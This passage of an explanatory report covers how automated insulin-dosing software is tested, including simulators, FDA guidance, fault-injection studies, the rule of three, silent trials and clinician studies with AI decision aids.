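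A simulator's predictions are harder to check for emergencies than for ordinary days, because researchers can't give volunteers 20 extra units of insulin to see whether the equations predict what happens. The predictions are therefore least certain in extreme conditions, where accuracy matters most for safety testing.

### What US rules require now

When the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019, it created a regulatory category for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump. To sell such software, a company needs clinical data that represent the people who will use it and the situations they will face. The company must also show in a study that users can operate the software safely, and test what happens when the software loses contact with another device and reconnects. Tandem's data-gap fault occurred under those conditions, but only if a reading was above 255 mg/dL,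 so a company could run this test and still miss the fault.

In November 2023, the FDA published nonbinding guidance titled *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Under this guidance, companies should define the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. The amount of supporting evidence should then depend on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that helps engineers choose between two designs, both of which they will test on people, needs less evidence than one that replaces a human trial. The guidance covers models built from physical or biological principles, like UVA/Padova, but not models learned purely from data.

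The FDA also recommends that automated insulin systems limit the risk from wrong sensor readings and wrong pump doses, and that developers simulate the effects of both, according to *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021).

### A test plan

A developer could start with ordinary days and then add problems:

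| Test | Example | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Normal days | A month of meals that vary in size and time | More low glucose than with the previous software |
| Worst case | A 100-gram meal that the user never enters | Repeated corrections that cause a severe low later |
| Lost sensor data | Gaps of five minutes to three hours, with readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL on either side | A sudden change in dose when contact returns |
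| Biased readings | A sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too high all night | True glucose stays low with no warning |
| Wrong settings | A correction factor of 30 instead of 45 | Lows that the software doesn't reduce |
| Extreme entries | .2 units, 0,2 units, 600 grams or a blank box | A dose that differs from the entry, or that ignores a missing number |
| Hostile inputs | False readings or commands chosen to do the most harm | Insulin above a fixed safety limit |

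*Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, which describes a simulator at Cambridge, recommends similar tests of rare but potentially harmful events, including communication failures and wrong carbohydrate estimates. Smaoui and colleagues' platform can add carbohydrate errors of up to 20%. For the woman who needs one unit per 10 grams, overestimating a 60-gram meal by 20% adds 1.2 units, enough to lower her glucose by 54 mg/dL. Such overestimates are common, so a good algorithm should be able to reduce background insulin early enough to offset part of the extra dose.

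Problems can also occur together. If each of six conditions had ten possible values, there would be a million combinations, and simulating a day of each for all 300 patients would take one computer about 19 years. Testers can instead try values on either side of every limit in the software, test every pair of conditions, and pick the rest at random. An attacker wouldn't choose inputs at random, so testers can better simulate an attack with a program that keeps adjusting the false readings to do more damage. They can also replace part of the software with a malicious model, as the makers of GlucOS did.

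### Injecting faults into the software

Zhou and colleagues tested two dosing algorithms by fault injection, which means putting errors into a system on purpose to see whether it stays safe. They ran OpenAPS, free software that people with diabetes have used to build their own automated systems, on models of ten real adults in the Glucosym simulator. They ran a simpler algorithm on ten simulated patients from the UVA/Padova simulator.

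Each run simulated about 12 hours without meals or exercise, similar to the night after dinner. For part of that time, a program changed a glucose reading or an insulin dose inside the dosing software. It could set the dose to zero, keep repeating an old value, substitute the highest or lowest permitted value, or add to or subtract from a value. The researchers combined 14 such changes with seven starting glucose levels and nine choices of timing, giving 882 runs per patient and 8,820 on each simulator.

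A run counted as hazardous if a risk score based on the patient's glucose was high and rising. That happened in 33.9% of the OpenAPS runs and 39.3% of the UVA/Padova runs. In the OpenAPS runs, the rate for individual patients ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%, so a developer who tested the software on only the most resilient patient would have thought it nearly safe.

The most dangerous faults set the glucose reading or the insulin dose to its maximum. The extra insulin kept lowering glucose after such a fault ended. If a fault had caused too little insulin, the software could give more afterwards. Hazards appeared about three hours after the fault on average, which would often leave time to respond. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, though, the hazard came before the fault, so the injected error could not have caused it.

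Every run contained a fault whose size the researchers chose, so these percentages are not the risk that a wearer faces on a given night. Nobody knows how often such faults occur, but if they occurred on one night in 1,000, a hazard rate of 33.9% would mean one hazard in about 2,950 nights.

Simulations are useful for comparing safeguards. Zhou and colleagues reran theirs with programs that detected danger and changed the dose. The best one used the glucose level, its direction and the amount of insulin still active, with limits fitted to each patient. It prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree, a learned model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, usually gave earlier warnings but prevented only 40.3% of the hazards. Its many false alarms also led to needless dose changes, which caused 227 new hazards.

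In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tested a more elaborate safeguard that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and plans a series of corrective doses. Of 17,640 runs, 6,545 (37%) were hazardous, defined as any glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. This definition includes a brief rise to 181 as well as a life-threatening low. The safeguard brought glucose back to its target range in 92.8% of the hazardous runs, compared with 50.9% for fixed rules alone.

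They also simulated an attacker who knew how the safeguard worked and stopped attacking whenever the safeguard was about to raise an alarm. Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 in every run. It left that range in 5,026 runs with a simpler safeguard that predicted only the next reading. In both tests, they assumed that the safeguard received true readings.

### Worst cases in intensive care

In intensive care, nurses may have to measure glucose every hour and adjust an insulin drip by hand. *In silico evaluation of a control system and algorithm* (Ortiz, Guarini and colleagues, 2010) describes a system designed to do this automatically, with a sensor under the skin and two pumps, one for insulin and one for glucose. Its target blood glucose was 100 mg/dL.

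The main worry was that sensor readings lag 5 to 10 minutes behind blood glucose. If glucose has already started to fall but the reading is still rising, the controller keeps adding insulin. It may then overcorrect in the other direction, and the swings can grow. To limit this, the controller used the last three readings as well as the current level to respond to the direction of change. Below 60 mg/dL, it cut insulin to a minimum and started the glucose pump. The minimum was above zero because stopping insulin completely could block the catheter and could lead to ketoacidosis in a patient who makes no insulin.

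Ortiz and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients of different weights and insulin sensitivities. The challenges ranged from a mild one, a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, to what they considered the worst possible conditions. After the meal, glucose peaked at 144 mg/dL in an 80-kilogram patient whose liver responded well to insulin. In one whose liver responded poorly, it peaked at 168 and stayed above 140 for 102 minutes. Glucose did not fall below 60 in either patient. The researchers reported that the system remained stable even under the severe challenges, and they recommended testing it on animals next.

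The simulation tested whether the controller could reach its glucose target, but not whether the target was good for patients, so an algorithm could pass every simulated test and still do harm if doctors had chosen the wrong target. Ortiz and colleagues cited evidence that keeping glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL saves lives in intensive care. But NICE-SUGAR, a trial of about 6,100 patients published in 2009, had found more deaths with a similar target (27.5%) than with a looser one (24.9%).

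### The rule of three

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each run has a chance p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

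That may not be enough for a product with many users. Simulating 300 patients for a year gives 109,500 patient-days. If those days were independent and none had a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 36,500 patient-days. At that rate, the 122,958 Tandem pumps recalled for unexpected boluses could together have failed more than three times a day.

However, simulated days are rarely independent. If a fault depends on something fixed about the patient, such as an unusually high sensitivity to insulin, simulating the same person for a year adds little information. The simulation is then effectively 300 tests rather than 109,500, which raises the upper limit to 1%. Repeating a run with the same patient, meals and random numbers adds no information.

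The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. If the simulated sensor never lost contact, a million clean runs would provide no evidence about how the algorithm handles data gaps. Testers should therefore report the conditions they covered as well as the number of runs.

### What a simulated patient can't reveal

A simulator usually tests the dosing algorithm but not the product around it. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes running the algorithm from AndroidAPS, a free phone app, on 30 simulated UVA/Padova patients. The researchers had rewritten the algorithm in MATLAB. Such a test can expose dangerous dosing decisions, but not a mistake in the original app's code or a lost connection to the pump. Because simulated patients don't type, it would also have missed the Omnipod's decimal-point fault.

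Engineers can easily close part of this gap by connecting the real phone and pump to the simulator, collecting the insulin in a container, and sending the measured amount back to the equations. Because the devices run in real time, simulating a night takes a whole night instead of a second, so engineers would save this method for the most important cases.

Results can also depend on the simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' 2021 study, an alarm program based on general medical guidelines raised false alarms for 2% of safe readings with OpenAPS on Glucosym, but for 99% with the other algorithm on UVA/Padova. A developer who had tested it only on the first pair would have thought it worked well. Because both the dosing algorithm and the simulator differed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

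If developers design and test an algorithm on the same simulator, it may also perform well only because it exploits simplifications in that simulator's equations. A second simulator from a different team provides a fairer test, but it won't reveal problems caused by something both simulators omit, such as a fever or a worn-out infusion site. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people, and recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs.

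### Simulated emergencies with real doctors

Some faults appear only when people use the software. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 specialists in childhood diabetes to treat a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which doctors have to adjust fluids, insulin and potassium together. The specialists could use a chatbot throughout. It was based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, had the latest treatment guidelines and could do calculations.

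Afterwards, the specialists rated the chatbot on a scale from −3 to +3, giving it +1.4 for novelty, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. They said that when they were busiest, its long answers took time to sort through and check. The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines, but someone had to enter every measurement, and it could not detect a change in the child's breathing or a laboratory result that was wrong because the blood sample had been damaged.

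Monzani and colleagues conclude that AI isn't ready to lead treatment of this emergency. They may be right, but their study didn't test an AI in charge, because a specialist led every session. It also had no comparison group without the chatbot, and the published results don't count treatment errors or delays. All 12 specialists had helped write Italian guidelines on the condition, so they had less to gain from an assistant than a junior doctor on a night shift. The study is better evidence that a tool with correct medical knowledge can still slow doctors down, which tests on virtual patients could not have shown.

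### Explanations that were wrong on purpose

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested what happens when software gives doctors bad reasons for its advice. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the factors that influenced each recommendation, such as a high blood sugar reading after the previous day's lunch.

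Eight clinicians, four of them with one to three years' experience, first set doses for 40 cases. Three experts had agreed on a reference dose for each one:

| What the clinicians saw | Average difference from the experts' dose | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

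For accuracy, only the improvement from the first row to the last was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the junior clinicians. The clinicians saw the same cases in every round, at least a week apart, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their effects, so that a high glucose reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the new explanations happened to make sense. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a harm. Junior clinicians were particularly affected.

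Ten cases and eight clinicians are too few to estimate how often a bad explanation would mislead someone. The recommended doses still came from the normal system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clinicians would have caught a dangerous dose. To test this, researchers could plant a few tenfold errors among ordinary recommendations in simulated cases and count how many the clinicians accepted. They could also pair each wrong dose with a convincing explanation, which might make clinicians less likely to question it. If so, the clinicians' confidence would be a poor measure of safety.

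### Dangerous orders for patients who don't exist

Hospitals can test their prescribing systems with invented patients too. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, provides a test in which staff enter dangerous orders, such as a drug the patient is allergic to or many times the usual dose, and record which ones produce a warning. David Classen and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open in 2020 that the average score at more than 2,300 hospitals rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without the right warning.

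These tests check the drug rules, the hospital's own settings and what appears on the screen, all of which a test of the algorithm alone would miss. A missing warning is hard to notice in daily use but obvious in a test, because the staff know it should appear. But the test orders need to follow the same route as real ones. In the veterans' records, drugs got the wrong numbers only when the mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together. If testers had entered an invented patient's drugs directly into VistA, every warning could have appeared correctly.

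### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's newer sepsis model this way. For an insulin algorithm, researchers would record each recommended dose beside the dose the doctor gave, then examine the largest differences.

Running the software on real patients' readings, without acting on its recommendations, can reveal problems that simulations miss. Suppose one ward's meters report glucose in millimoles per litre, but the software treats the numbers as milligrams per decilitre. It would interpret a high reading of 15 mmol/L (270 mg/dL) as a life-threatening low of 15 mg/dL and recommend no insulin. Researchers could find this error on the first day, before any patient missed a dose.

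But a silent trial can't show what would have happened if the patient had received the recommended dose. If a doctor gave 6 units and the software suggested 9, the next glucose reading reflects only the 6 units. A simulator can test both doses, but only on a model of the patient. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors would notice a bad recommendation, so it doesn't replace tests like those of He and colleagues.

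### From simulation to 16 patients

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took an insulin algorithm through several of these stages. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to choose actions that score well. Trying random insulin doses on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers first built a model of how patients respond.

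This model learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whereas UVA/Padova uses hand-written equations for the stomach and liver. Its glucose predictions were off by about 38 mg/dL on average in one set of patients and 41 in another. The researchers trained the dosing algorithm on this model and also trained it to imitate doctors, which kept it from choosing doses far outside normal practice. Before using it in a hospital, they tested it on data with random errors added and some values removed.

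They then tested it in four steps:

1. They compared its doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients. On average, it differed from an expert panel by 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. Experts compared its plans with the actual treatment of 45 patients from outside the hospital where the researchers had developed it. They preferred the software's plan about 64% of the time, without knowing which was which.
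3. Specialists judged its recommendations at the bedside for 20 current patients. At a second review, they adopted 77.5% of them.
4. In a trial, 16 patients received treatment guided by the software for five days, with doctors free to reject its advice. They adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

The first two steps, which Wang and colleagues call simulation, were reviews of past cases. Such reviews can show whether experts approve of a dose but not how it affects patients. Only the last step measured the treatment's effect on glucose. Average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

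The trial had no comparison group, and people admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control often improve under ordinary care. It was also too small to show that severe lows were rare. None occurred among the 16 patients, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate at 17% by exact calculation, or 19% by the rule of three. The true rate was probably far lower, since doctors checked every dose. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would have required about 3,000 patients with no severe lows.
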